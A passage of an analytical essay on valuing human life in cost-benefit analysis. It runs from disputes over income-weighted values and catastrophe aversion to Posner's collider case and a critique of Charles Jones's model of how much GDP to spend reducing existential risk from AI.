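Broome has since denied that agencies can value a risk without valuing a life. In *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon* (2024), he imagines *n* similar people, one of whom will die at random. The expected loss is the average of the losses from each possible death. These losses are all equally bad, so the average equals the loss from one particular death, and society should pay as much to save an unknown person as a known one. Fairness may still favour the known person, because spreading a risk over everyone seems fairer than concentrating it on one, but Broome treats fairness as a separate consideration. He has also become more willing to use the economists' numbers. In 1978 he thought the attempt to value life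 in money was more or less doomed, but in the 2024 article he derives money values from what people pay to reduce small risks, then corrects them for differences in what money is worth to rich and poor.

### Whether life and money share a scale

Some critics think no correction would be enough, because they believe lives and money are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures both. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that people value different goods in different ways, not just to different degrees. Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling argue in their book *Priceless* that human lives have no price and that deaths are not mere costs. Cass Sunstein sets out their case, then disagrees with it, in *Your Money or Your Life*, his review of the book for The New Republic. Ackerman and Heinzerling say that cost-benefit analysis in effect licenses companies to kill people at a stated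 price. They also say that one price per life ignores how people die. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people but provoked a far stronger reaction than suicide, which kills some 30,500 Americans each year. Wage studies also record what workers want for risks to themselves, but not what they would pay to protect their children.

Analysts could meet the last two complaints by using different values for different deaths and by counting concern for others. Sunstein accepts that a single figure is crude. He answers the charge that lives have no price with the familiar reply that every regulatory limit implies one. He supposes that cutting the permitted arsenic in drinking water from ten parts per billion to three would cost $900 million a year and prevent at most five deaths, or at least $180 million per death prevented. Nobody proposes to remove all carbon monoxide from the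 air, since that would mean giving up the internal combustion engine. Shrader-Frechette (2005), a philosopher of science sympathetic to environmentalists, argues in *A Defense of Risk-Cost-Benefit Analysis* that although wisdom may tell us life has infinite value, no society has the resources to save every life, and that the critics have not explained how they would distribute what there is.

The argument from budgets proves less than its defenders suppose. A woman who turns down a job abroad to look after her father has given up a salary, but it doesn't follow that a slightly higher salary would have changed her mind. She may have thought that money was the wrong kind of reason to leave him. Anderson can likewise agree that officials must choose, but deny that their choices reveal a price for life.

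Still, one version of the argument doesn't require a common scale for lives and money. If $180 million would prevent one death through stricter arsenic limits, or eighteen deaths through another measure at $10 million each, the choice is between saving one life and saving eighteen. Someone who refuses to weigh lives against money should still care about the other seventeen. A government can use this comparison to divide a safety budget, but not to decide how large the budget should be. To decide that, officials have to weigh deaths against schools or lower taxes, and the critics' objection to doing so has not been refuted.

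Shrader-Frechette also replies that cost-benefit analysis can accommodate the critics' own values, since analysts can choose whatever weights they like. The philosopher Alan Gewirth holds that people have a right not to be caused to contract cancer, and that nobody may trade this right for other benefits. An analyst who agreed could assign minus infinity to any violation of it. But almost every industrial policy carries some chance of causing a cancer, so almost all of them would score minus infinity, whether the chance was one in a billion or one in two. Broome found the same problem with infinite compensation. The analyst could instead rank policies by their chance of violating the right, but then the tiniest reduction in that chance would outrank any other gain. The remaining option is to give violations a large finite weight, which puts a price on the right.

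### Why a harm might count for more than a benefit

Gregory Keating, an American law professor, accepts that regulators must make trade-offs, but he denies that any harm can be justified by a large enough amount of any benefit. He argues in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm* that death, disability and disease take away powers that people need whatever their aims, while few benefits add to anyone's powers as much. Extraordinary hand-eye coordination, for example, is indispensable to a top tennis player but of little use to a law professor. He also objects that cost-benefit analysis treats society like one person accepting a risk for a gain, when often some people gain and others die.

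Part of the dispute is about consent. The workers in a wage study took a dangerous job and get extra pay for it. People who live downwind of a factory were never offered that trade, so an analyst who applies the workers' figure to them assumes a consent they never gave. A factory could make up for lesser injuries by paying the victims afterwards. Keating (2003), in *Pressing Precaution Beyond the Point of Cost-Justification*, argues that payment cannot make up for death or something close to it, so anyone who imposes such a risk owes people fair treatment at the time.

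American statutes contain two standards that are usually stricter than cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a factory's fumes will kill ten people. Filters costing $20 million would save five of them, better filters costing another $60 million would save three more, and only closing the factory would save the last two.

- At $10 million a life, a cost-benefit test requires the basic filters, at $4 million for each life saved, and rejects the better ones, at $20 million.
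- Under a feasibility standard, such as the Clean Air Act's rule for hazardous air pollutants, the factory must install both if the risk is significant and the industry can bear the cost.
- Under a safe-level standard, such as the 1996 Food Quality Protection Act's rule for pesticide residues, regulators look only at whether a significant risk remains. If one does, the factory must close.

Keating defends both stricter standards. Economists reply that money spent on the better filters could bring benefits elsewhere. At $10 million a life, the extra $60 million could save six people elsewhere instead of three near the factory. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, whom Keating quotes, maintain that people are worse off overall whenever fairness leads to a different rule from the one based on welfare economics. Sometimes both options cause deaths, and giving priority to avoiding harm doesn't settle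 the choice. For example, it doesn't determine how long the US Food and Drug Administration should spend screening medicines. Sunstein points out in his review that more careful screening prevents some deaths from bad drugs and causes others by delaying good ones.

In one of his answers, Keating cites a statistician's comparison, in which male smokers lose an average of 2,250 days of life and unmarried men lose 3,500. This seems to imply that a rational government would set up dating services before it regulated diet drinks, and Keating takes that as a sign that the economists' logic has left something out. The example is weak because healthier men may be more likely to marry, and an economist can also object to officials meddling in people's love lives. Keating's better argument is an observation by the philosopher Annette Baier that there is almost always a more efficient use for lifesaving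 money than saving the people who could be saved now. A government that always waited for the better use would let many people die.

Baier's point matters for the factory because nobody has promised to spend the $60 million on saving lives elsewhere. If the regulator doesn't require the better filters, the owners and their customers keep the money. Requiring the filters may then mean that each of 60 million buyers pays a dollar more, and Keating can say that no buyer's dollar is comparable to a neighbour's life. If the money would otherwise go to a hospital, his argument is much weaker, because there are serious harms on both sides.

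The word "significant" is also a problem for him. Neither of the stricter standards requires regulators to remove insignificant risks, and without that exemption they could hardly permit driving. But a risk that is insignificant to each person can kill many people. If regulators ignored a 1 in 1 million risk to each of 300 million people, they would ignore 300 expected deaths that a cost-benefit analysis would count.

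### Rich and poor people at the same risk

A cost-benefit analysis may not count those deaths equally, because willingness to pay rises with wealth. Suppose two people each face an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death, and one has $1 million and the other $4 million, counting future earnings. If utility is the square root of wealth for a living person and zero for a dead one, the poorer person has a utility of 1,000 and the richer 2,000. One more dollar adds 1/2,000 of a unit of utility for the poorer person and 1/4,000 for the richer. Jones-Lee's formula divides the utility each would lose by dying by the utility of one more dollar, which gives a VSL of $2 million for the poorer person and $8 million for the richer. The poorer person would pay $200 to remove the risk, and the richer $800. An agency that used the average VSL of $5 million for both would value removing the risk at $500 for each.

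*The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction* (Adler, Hammitt and Treich, 2012) compares sums of money like these with the results of several social welfare functions. A utilitarian function adds up everyone's expected utility. Removing the risk adds 0.1 units for the poorer person and 0.2 for the richer, so the richer person still counts for more because he has more to lose, but only twice as much instead of four times. A prioritarian function gives extra weight to gains for people who are worse off. In its ex ante form, the analyst transforms each person's expected utility using a curve that flattens as it rises, then adds up the results. If the curve is a logarithm, the two risk reductions count equally, because the poorer person has half as much to lose but each unit of his utility counts double. A curve that flattened faster would favour the poorer person.

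| Approach | Value of removing the poorer person's risk | Value of removing the richer person's risk | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual values | $200 | $800 | A dollar counts the same whoever has it |
| One common value | $500 | $500 | Equal risk reductions count equally, whatever people would pay |
| Utilitarian social welfare function | 0.1 | 0.2 | Analysts can compare people's welfare, and a unit counts the same for everyone |
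| Ex ante prioritarian function with a logarithm | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | Analysts can compare people's welfare, and a unit counts for more to people with worse prospects |

A common value can hurt poor people when they have to share the cost, even though it looks like the fairest way to use money. Suppose that removing both risks costs $900, which the two people split evenly. The benefits total $1,000 whether we use individual values or the common value, so the project passes either way. Yet the poorer person pays $450 for something worth $200 to him. He gains 0.1 units of utility from the lower risk and loses 0.225 from the payment, while the richer person gains 0.2 and loses about 0.11. Total utility falls, so the project fails on the utilitarian function. If the richer person paid $720 and the poorer $180, both would gain and the project would pass. Changing who pays can therefore change the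 result under a social welfare function, but it doesn't change either total in dollars.

Unweighted sums rest on the test that Kaldor and Hicks proposed, which Broome considers thoroughly discredited. In his example, the hovel of a poor man, Lazarus, slightly spoils the view of a rich man, Dives. Dives would be willing to pay Lazarus enough to make him agree to move. The test therefore counts moving Lazarus as an improvement even if he is never paid, although he ends up in a worse neighbourhood and Dives gains only a slightly better view. Kaplow and Shavell answer, in Keating's account, that the tax system should redistribute wealth and other laws should maximise it. That division is reasonable where the taxes exist, but redistribution cannot help a poor person whom the policy has already killed.

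The argument that taxes can correct for income-based values also fails across borders. In its 2023 estimate of the damage from carbon emissions, the EPA valued deaths in each country in proportion to national income. According to Broome, a Swiss life counted about the same as 20 Bangladeshi lives, although the agency uses a single value for rich and poor Americans. No tax system moves money from Switzerland to Bangladesh on anything like the scale needed to correct for this. A 1995 report to the UN's climate panel caused months of protest from poor countries because it implied that an American life was worth about 20 Indian ones. That report at least allowed that policymakers might adjust the figures.

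Broome proposes using distributional weights, as the British Treasury does, but setting them so that a year of healthy life counts equally for everyone. If the richer of two people would pay four times as much for such a year, a dollar gained or lost by the poorer person counts four times as much as a dollar gained or lost by the richer one. Because the weights apply to all gains and losses, not only to safety, they preserve each person's own trade-offs between safety and other goods, which a common value for life alone would distort. Broome admits that a healthy year is not equally good for everyone, but thinks it is a much worse approximation to treat a dollar as equally good for everyone.

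Adler and colleagues do not recommend any of the functions they compare, and none has every property people might want. Many people regard one accident that kills 1,000 as worse than 1,000 separate deaths, but neither cost-benefit analysis nor any standard welfare function gives that result. To get it, the analyst has to apply another curve, one that flattens as it rises, to the total welfare of the whole population, so that each additional death in the same event counts for more than the one before.

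## Does the valuation still work when everyone is at risk at once?

Every dispute so far has concerned deaths that leave most people alive. The risk of extinction can be large, and extinction would kill everyone at once, leaving no one to inherit anything or receive compensation.

### Risks too large for a slope

Because the VSL is a slope at small risks, multiplying it by a large risk gives too high a figure. A simple example shows how much too high. Suppose that a person who lives gets utility

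u(c) = ū − 1/c

from lifetime consumption c, where ū is a constant that sets how good it is to be alive. Measure consumption so that its present level is 1, and give death a utility of 0. Extra consumption then adds utility at the rate 1/c² = 1, so by Jones-Lee's formula the VSL at a negligible risk is ū − 1. The economists Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, report that most estimates lie between 3 and 10 times lifetime income or consumption. A VSL of 6 times consumption makes ū equal to 7, and life at present consumption is then worth 6.

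With a probability p of dying, expected utility is 6(1 − p). If the person gives up a fraction w of consumption to remove the risk, he lives for certain with utility 7 − 1/(1 − w). The most he would pay makes these equal:

7 − 1/(1 − w) = 6(1 − p), so w = 6p/(1 + 6p).

| Risk removed | VSL multiplied by the risk | Most the person would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.006% of consumption | 0.006% of consumption |
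| 1% | 6% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 60% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 300% | 75% |
| 100% | 600% | 85.7% |

At a 50% risk of death, multiplying the VSL by the risk gives three times everything the person has. He would pay only six sevenths of his consumption even to escape certain death, because in this example living on the remaining seventh is no better than death. Martin and Pindyck cite a similar result from Hugonnier and colleagues, who estimate a VSL of about $8.4 million but find that people would pay only $447,000 to avoid certain death.

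The error depends on how large the risk is to each person, not on how many people share it. Martin and Pindyck calculate that the American population is worth about $3,000 trillion at the VSL, nearly four times the present value of the country's output over the next 40 years. They conclude that adding up VSLs overstates what society would pay when large numbers of lives are at stake. I think that is too broad. If all Americans faced a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying together, they would pay a total of about $30 billion to remove it, which they could easily afford. The $3,000 trillion figure is misleading only if it is read as the price of saving the whole population from certain death.

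The valuation also depends on whether people are paying to remove a risk or being paid to accept it. The person who would pay 37.5% of his consumption to remove a 10% risk would accept that risk only if his consumption tripled. Above a risk of 1 in 7, no increase would be enough, because his utility can never exceed 7 however rich he becomes. For a tiny risk, the amount he would pay and the amount he would accept are almost the same, but for a large one the valuation depends on whether people are entitled to be free of the risk.

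### A thousand deaths or a small chance of a million

Martin and Pindyck worked out how large a cut in everyone's consumption would be as bad as the death of a given fraction of the population, chosen at random. With the utility function and VSL above, their formula also reduces to 6p/(1 + 6p), where p is now the fraction who die, so the certain death of one person in ten is as bad as a 37.5% cut. An analyst who relies on this formula will treat the certain loss of a tenth of humanity and a 10% chance of losing all of it as equally bad, because each person's risk is 10% in both cases and the method uses no other information about the deaths.

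Suppose a million people live in a region where each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from pollution this year. About 1,000 of them will die, almost certainly between 900 and 1,100. In another region of a million people, the only danger is a dam with a 1 in 1,000 chance of bursting this year and killing them all. At a VSL of $10 million, each person in either region would pay about $10,000 to eliminate that risk, for a total of $10 billion per region.

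Someone who would spend more on the dam is catastrophe averse. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines catastrophe aversion as preferring the less spread-out of two distributions of deaths with the same average. Standard cost-benefit analysis is neutral between the two, but some European regulators require an accident's probability to fall more than proportionately as its death toll rises. Under one such rule, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely.

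Surveys mostly find that the public does not want a premium for preventing catastrophes. Rheinberger and Treich tabulate 19 results from studies that asked people to choose between risks to other people's lives. In 13, people preferred the more catastrophic option, in three they preferred the less catastrophic one, and three were mixed. In one study, Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground were worse than the same number in separate accidents. 20% thought the single accident was worse, while 67% thought the separate ones were. These surveys are weak evidence about extinction because the answers are hypothetical and change with the wording, and most of the questions involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. But they undermine the claim that a premium for catastrophes reflects what people want.

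Catastrophe aversion also conflicts with spreading risk fairly. In an experiment by Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin, 100 islanders each have a 15% chance of dying from a disease, and serum is limited. Equal doses would cut everyone's risk to 10%. Giving double doses to only the 50 northerners would cut their risk to 5% but leave the southerners at 15%. Ten people die on average either way, and 52 of the 53 people asked chose equal doses. But equal doses make the number of deaths slightly less predictable, so a catastrophe-averse official should favour the northerners. The reason is clearer with two people. If one is certain to die and the other is safe, exactly one dies. If each instead has an independent 50% chance of dying, the risk is fair, but there is a 1 in 4 chance that both die. Ralph Keeney proved in 1980 that this conflict is unavoidable when risks are independent.

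An extinction risk is perfectly fair in this sense, since everyone alive faces the same chance of dying and the same outcome. A person who dislikes unequal outcomes might even prefer it to a disaster that kills half of us. Schelling argued that a family of four who must fly when one of four aircraft has an unknown defect should all take the same plane. Each has the same chance of surviving as if they flew separately, and it is very unlikely that any of them will be left to mourn the others. Applied to humanity, this reasoning counts the absence of mourners as a point in favour of extinction. But the family's decision looks sensible partly because the rest of the world carries on after the crash.

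Sunstein proposes giving extra weight to the largest disasters, and I find his reason better than a general dislike of spread in the number of deaths. He compares a one in a million chance that 200 million Americans die with the certain death of 200. He thinks losing two thirds of the country would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people, presumably because society would lose a great deal besides the lives. An analyst can try to value those further losses directly. A general rule of catastrophe aversion would instead override people's own preferences about risk. If the dam's chance of bursting fell to 1 in 1,100, each of its million neighbours would be safer than the people exposed to the pollution, but a regulator averse enough to catastrophe would still prefer the pollution.

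### Compensation without survivors

In the polluted region, residents could actually pay the compensation that Kaldor and Hicks left hypothetical. If every resident contributed $1,000, the fund could pay about $1 million to the family of each person who died. After the dam burst, the same contributions could help only relatives who lived elsewhere, and after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. Any compensation for the risk must therefore come as benefits that people enjoy before the catastrophe. A project that promises benefits only after the danger has passed can't compensate anyone if it goes wrong.

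The lack of heirs affects the VSL itself. A worker who accepts a dangerous job usually knows that his savings will go to someone, and Jones-Lee's formula subtracts the value of this from what he loses by dying. Martin and Pindyck's model includes this value by assuming that a dead person's wealth passes to the living. With a VSL of 7 times lifetime consumption and the utility curve used above, they find that a death is as bad for society as an 88% drop in a living person's wealth. Assuming that heirs survive is reasonable for a pandemic, which was their subject. In an extinction the heirs die too, so figures taken from ordinary jobs probably understate what people would pay to prevent it.

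### Why the payments don't add up

Humanity faces several possible catastrophes, and an analyst who values each one separately can recommend too much prevention. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show this in *Averting Catastrophes* with two disasters that will each halve later consumption unless society prevents them. Consumption, c, is 1 today, and welfare is the sum of −1/c today and −1/c later. If nobody acts, later consumption falls to a quarter.

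Suppose society would give up 40% of its consumption, now and in the future, to prevent either of two disasters. It would give up only 60% to prevent both, not 80%, because losing consumption hurts more when less is left. If preventing each disaster costs 35% of consumption, each project passes a cost-benefit test by itself, since 40% is more than 35%, but the best choice is to carry out only one.

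| | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Society would pay 33% to prevent a disaster if that were the only one it faced, but 40% if another were also looming. This is because the other disaster will make people poorer, and poorer people suffer more from a further loss. In a summary of this research, the American Economic Association concludes that a defence against asteroids becomes less valuable once climate change is no longer a threat.

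Martin and Pindyck then apply the method to seven dangers, using figures they call rough: a "mega-virus", climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Preventing all seven would bring more benefit than cost, but if people are moderately averse to risk, society should prevent only five, leaving out climate catastrophe and earthquakes. If people are more averse to risk, it should prevent four, including climate catastrophe, because a rare but very severe loss weighs more heavily.

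Society would permanently give up about 10% of consumption to remove the risk of pandemics like the influenza of 1918, according to estimates in the pandemic paper published in *The Economic Journal* in 2021. About 40% of that amount is due to the background threat of severe recessions. Cutting the VSL from 7 times lifetime consumption to 3 roughly halves the estimate. The estimate rises to 18% under the paper's alternative assumption that pandemics are more likely.

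These results only partly apply to extinction. Suppose the person in the earlier example faces two independent causes of death, each with a 10% chance. He would pay 37.5% of his consumption to remove either one, but about 53% to remove both, so the payment for both is still not the sum of the separate payments. But the second danger does not raise what he would pay to remove the first. Recessions make other losses worse because they leave survivors poorer, whereas a second cause of death only makes him less likely to be alive, both to benefit from removing the first and to bear the cost of doing so. In this example, those two effects cancel exactly.

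### A price for destroying the Earth

Physicists began colliding gold nuclei at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider on Long Island in 2000. A few people worried that the collisions might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical kind of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself and so destroy the planet. The Harvard Crimson gives two estimates of the danger, an upper bound of 1 in 500,000 over ten years and a figure of about 1 in 500 million. The case is a good test of the method because a disaster would kill everyone, but the risk to each person is far too small for the curve in the first table to matter.

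Richard Posner, Becker's partner on the blog, used the collider as one of four cases in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. According to *The Big One* (Parson, 2007), Posner argued that a simple framework based on cost-benefit analysis could assess all four. But he used very different values for a life. A hostile review from the Mises Institute quotes his estimate of $600 trillion for the extinction of the human race. Spread over 12 billion people, the population Posner assumed in another calculation, that is $50,000 each. Yet according to Reason, for a bioterrorist attack that killed 100 million Americans, he used $7 million a life and added $300 trillion for pain and suffering, for a total of $1,000 trillion. On these figures, the end of humanity would be a smaller loss than the death of 100 million Americans. Rheinberger and Treich cite a third value, $28 million a life, which Posner used for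 extinction in the year 2100 to reflect its horror.

When a risk is already small, I think making it smaller does not make the life at risk less valuable. This counts against defending the $50,000 on the grounds that people hardly notice very small risks and would pay almost nothing to remove them. In the worked example, the payment per unit of risk is 6/(1 + 6p) times consumption, which rises slightly as the risk shrinks and then levels off. It is 3.75 times consumption at a risk of 10%, 5.7 at 1%, and practically 6 at anything much smaller. The Ontario survey's results fit this pattern. If people do treat a 1 in 500,000 risk as zero, that is a reason to distrust their answers, because half a million such risks, taken one after another, would leave humanity with only a 37% chance of survival.

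Posner had a fair reason to go below $7 million, since that is an American figure and most people are poorer than Americans. But if the VSL rises in proportion to income, $50,000 would be right only if incomes worldwide were less than a hundredth of American incomes. Another possible justification is that $600 trillion is nearer to what humanity could actually pay to escape certain extinction. That may be so, but multiplying such a sum by a tiny probability is also a mistake, because the VSL is the right figure to multiply for a small risk. The person in the example would pay six sevenths of his consumption to avoid certain death, and scaling that down to a 1 in 500,000 risk gives a seventh of what he would really pay to avoid that risk.

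The objection fails for large risks, where people would pay less per unit of risk as the risk grows. This is because they run out of money, not because they value their lives less.

The choice of value matters greatly for the collider. According to Resources for the Future's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Posner said that a one-in-many-million chance of destroying the world was not enough to stop $750 million a year of federal funding for particle physics. The last column of the table shows the largest yearly risk of extinction that the research would justify if it were worth $750 million a year more than it costs, which is a generous assumption.

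| Value of a life | Loss if 12 billion people die | Expected loss at 1 in 500,000 | Expected loss at 1 in 500 million | Largest yearly risk justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $600 trillion | $1.2 billion | $1.2 million | 1 in 800,000 |
| $7 million | $84,000 trillion | $168 billion | $168 million | 1 in 112 million |
| $28 million | $336,000 trillion | $672 billion | $672 million | 1 in 448 million |

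If the danger is 1 in 500 million, the research passes at all three values. At the upper bound, about 1 in 5 million a year, it passes only at $50,000 a life. Posner's verdict therefore holds if the lower estimate is right, but otherwise depends on a value he had no good reason to use. None of these calculations includes people who might have lived later.

*The Black Hole Case* (2009), by the legal scholar Eric Johnson, examines a similar dispute over the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva as a problem for judges. Some plaintiffs feared that the collider would create a black hole that grew instead of evaporating, and no court had ruled on the merits when Johnson wrote. The cost-benefit formula gives an ordinary number when the value of each life and the number of people are both finite, as the table shows, although Johnson headed one section "The Cost-Benefit Formula Blows Up". His argument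 about the evidence is stronger. He argues that every potential expert witness has a personal stake, whether in a scientific career or in survival, and that judges can't easily check the physics. He suggests that courts examine whether the theory behind a safety claim could be defective, whether the scientific work could be faulty, and whether the researchers could have been careless or biased.

Those checks can change the answer as much as the value assigned to a life can. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument for the 1 in 500 million figure contains a serious mistake, and that the risk would then be 1 in 10,000. The overall risk is about 1 in 10 million, nearly all of it from the possible mistake. At $7 million a life, the expected loss rises from $168 million to about $8.6 billion.

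## How much spending on AI safety would the standard valuation justify?

At the official American figure of $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head (about $85,000). *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), starts from this calculation. If the danger arrives once, some time in the next 10 to 20 years, spreading the payment over those years gives 5% to 10% of income a year. The calculation counts only people alive today. A 1% risk is also small enough that multiplying it by the value of a life gives close to what people would actually pay, which isn't true of large risks.

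The $100,000 is what people would pay to eliminate the risk entirely. No one can offer that, so Jones needs to know how much of the risk a given amount of money would remove.

### Effectiveness times risk times the value of life

Jones imagines a typical person with income *y* who spends *x* on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c = y − x. At the end of a period of about ten years, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as spending rises. If it doesn't, the person enjoys the rest of his life, whose utility is V, multiplied by a factor β because it comes later. He chooses *x* to make this as large as possible:

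u(c) + [1 − δ(x)]·β·V.

Spending one more dollar costs him the marginal utility of consumption, u′(c). It gains him the fall in risk, −δ′(x), times the value of the life he may keep. At the best level of spending the two are equal:

u′(c) = −δ′(x)·β·V.

Multiplying both sides by x, dividing them by u′(c)·c, and then multiplying and dividing the right side by δ(x) gives Jones's rule:

x/c = [−δ′(x)·x / δ(x)] × δ(x) × [β·V / (u′(c)·c)].

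So spending relative to consumption equals effectiveness times risk times the value of remaining life. Effectiveness here is an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The last term is the VSL measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 a head, so $10 million is roughly 180 years' worth. Jones takes the risk to be 1% and thinks it plausible that 1% more spending would lower the risk by at least 0.01% of its level, an elasticity of 0.01. Then

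0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

In a draft from January 2025, Jones wrote that spending at least 1.8% of GDP was "likely optimal". By March he had changed this to "could be optimal".

### The full model

The rule treats its terms as fixed, although effectiveness and the remaining risk both depend on how much people already spend. The full model therefore gives the risk a definite shape:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)·δ₀ + φ·δ₀·e^(−αx).

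Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and α sets how quickly spending removes it. Jones derives α from ξ, the share of the removable risk that would be eliminated if the country spent its entire GDP on the problem for one year.

In Jones's baseline, the risk is 1% and half of it can be removed. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.75%, according to the slides Jones presented in August 2025. The danger comes after ten years. A 40-year-old with 40 years to live would by then have 30 left, so Jones lowers the value of a life from $10 million to $7.5 million, and he discounts at 1% a year. The utility function is ū − 1/c, as in the examples above.

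With these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The table gives his results when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
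| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| The danger comes after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

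More effective spending lowers the answer from 15.8% to 12.5%, because less money is then enough to remove most of what can be removed.

Jones also works out when the best policy is to spend nothing. That happens if even the first dollar costs more than it gains, which with his approximations means

ξ × T × WTP < 1.

A country should spend on safety if three numbers multiply to more than 1: the effectiveness of spending, the years before the danger arrives, and what a person would pay, in years of GDP, to be rid of all the removable risk. After the adjustments for age and discounting, a life is worth about 120 years of consumption, so removing half a percentage point of risk is worth 0.6 of a year. At the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. If spending were a fifth as effective, or only a fifth as much of the risk were removable, the product would be 0.6 and the country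 should spend nothing. It should also spend nothing if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

Because these inputs are uncertain, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, ξ from 0 to 0.99, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the wait from 5 to 20 years. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. Jones chose these ranges and treated every value within them as equally likely, so the results are no more reliable than those choices.

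Only the last row of the table counts people not yet born. Jones adds one generation the size of the present population. He values each member's life at twice the remaining life of an average American, who is about 40, because a newborn has a whole life ahead. He calculates that this triples what is at stake and raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of GDP. He calls this a limited degree of altruism. The model does not settle how many future people to count, or whether to count them at all, which depends on disputed theories of population.

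### Ten years of spending at one year's cost

The 15.8% doesn't fit with Jones's initial calculation, in which removing all of a 1% risk was worth 5% to 10% of income a year. In the model, people give up 15.8% a year to remove a third of that risk. Over ten years, they spend 1.58 years of GDP to remove two thirds of the removable risk, although they would pay only 0.6 of a year's GDP to remove all of it.

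The mismatch appears to come from the length of the period. Jones values a life at 180 years of consumption, but one period in the model lasts ten years, so a person who gives up 15.8% of his consumption does so for ten years. The equations compare the full value of his life with only one year of that sacrifice. Counting all ten years makes the value of life one-tenth as large relative to the sacrifice. The same error affects the rule of thumb: 0.01 × 1% × $10 million is $1,000 a person for the whole decade, or about 0.18% of consumption a year instead of 1.8%.

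With the correction, T drops out of the condition for spending nothing, which becomes ξ × WTP < 1. At Jones's baseline, spending a year's GDP would remove half of the risk, and removing all of it is worth 0.6 of a year's GDP. The country would therefore pay a year's GDP for a benefit worth 0.3 of that, so the best policy is to spend nothing. The same would be true in most of his simulations.

Jones's conclusion still holds at higher risks. The formula uses only the product of the risk and the value of a life, so with a value one-tenth as large, his table gives the same spending at ten times the risk. The best spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year if the risk over the decade is 10%, and 8.3% if it is 5%. Below a risk of about 2.4%, people who care only about themselves should spend nothing, at least if spending reduces the risk as effectively as the baseline assumes. If they also count one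 future generation in the way Jones does, the best spending at a 1% risk is about 5% of GDP. Jones presents his result as one that doesn't depend on future generations, but at his baseline risk, spending anything is justified only if people count them.

### Two inputs without data

The justified spending depends on how large the risk is and how much of it money can remove, and Jones assumes both. He defends his 1% risk figure on the grounds that experts fear worse. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, and the averages were above 10%. But the questions covered the long run rather than the next ten years, and they combined extinction with permanent disempowerment, whereas the VSL applies only to death.

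At a conference in 2025, the economist Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York praised the paper as "admirably bold" in his *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*. But he doubted the survey, because people overstate small probabilities and judge a danger by how easily they can imagine it. He quoted Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, who complained that many of the questions were asked from the perspective of people already worried about extinction. A change of wording doubles the survey's median, which raises the spending justified by the corrected model from 8.3% of GDP to 15.8%.

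There is even less evidence for how effective the spending would be. Lashkari's slide has two question marks beside Jones's elasticity of 0.01. Jones offers no evidence for his assumption that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, and it is hard to see what evidence there could be, since no country has spent anything like that on a single research problem. According to Gilson (2026), Jones told Stanford's business school that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

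The curve Jones chose also matters, because it makes the first billion dollars hardly more effective than the hundredth, although a field that has had little money probably still has some cheap and useful things left to do. A break-even calculation doesn't need the curve. With about 340 million Americans valued at $10 million each, lowering everyone's risk by one percentage point is worth $34 trillion. In his slides, Jones says it is straightforward to justify $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP. A single payment of that size is worth making if it lowers the risk by 0.003 percentage points, or 1 in 34,000. At Jones's baseline effectiveness, it would lower the risk by only about 0.0012 points, a benefit worth $39 billion. A programme two and a half times as effective would break even. Experts can at least argue about whether a particular $100 billion programme would do that much, but no one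 can do the same for the effect of spending the entire GDP.

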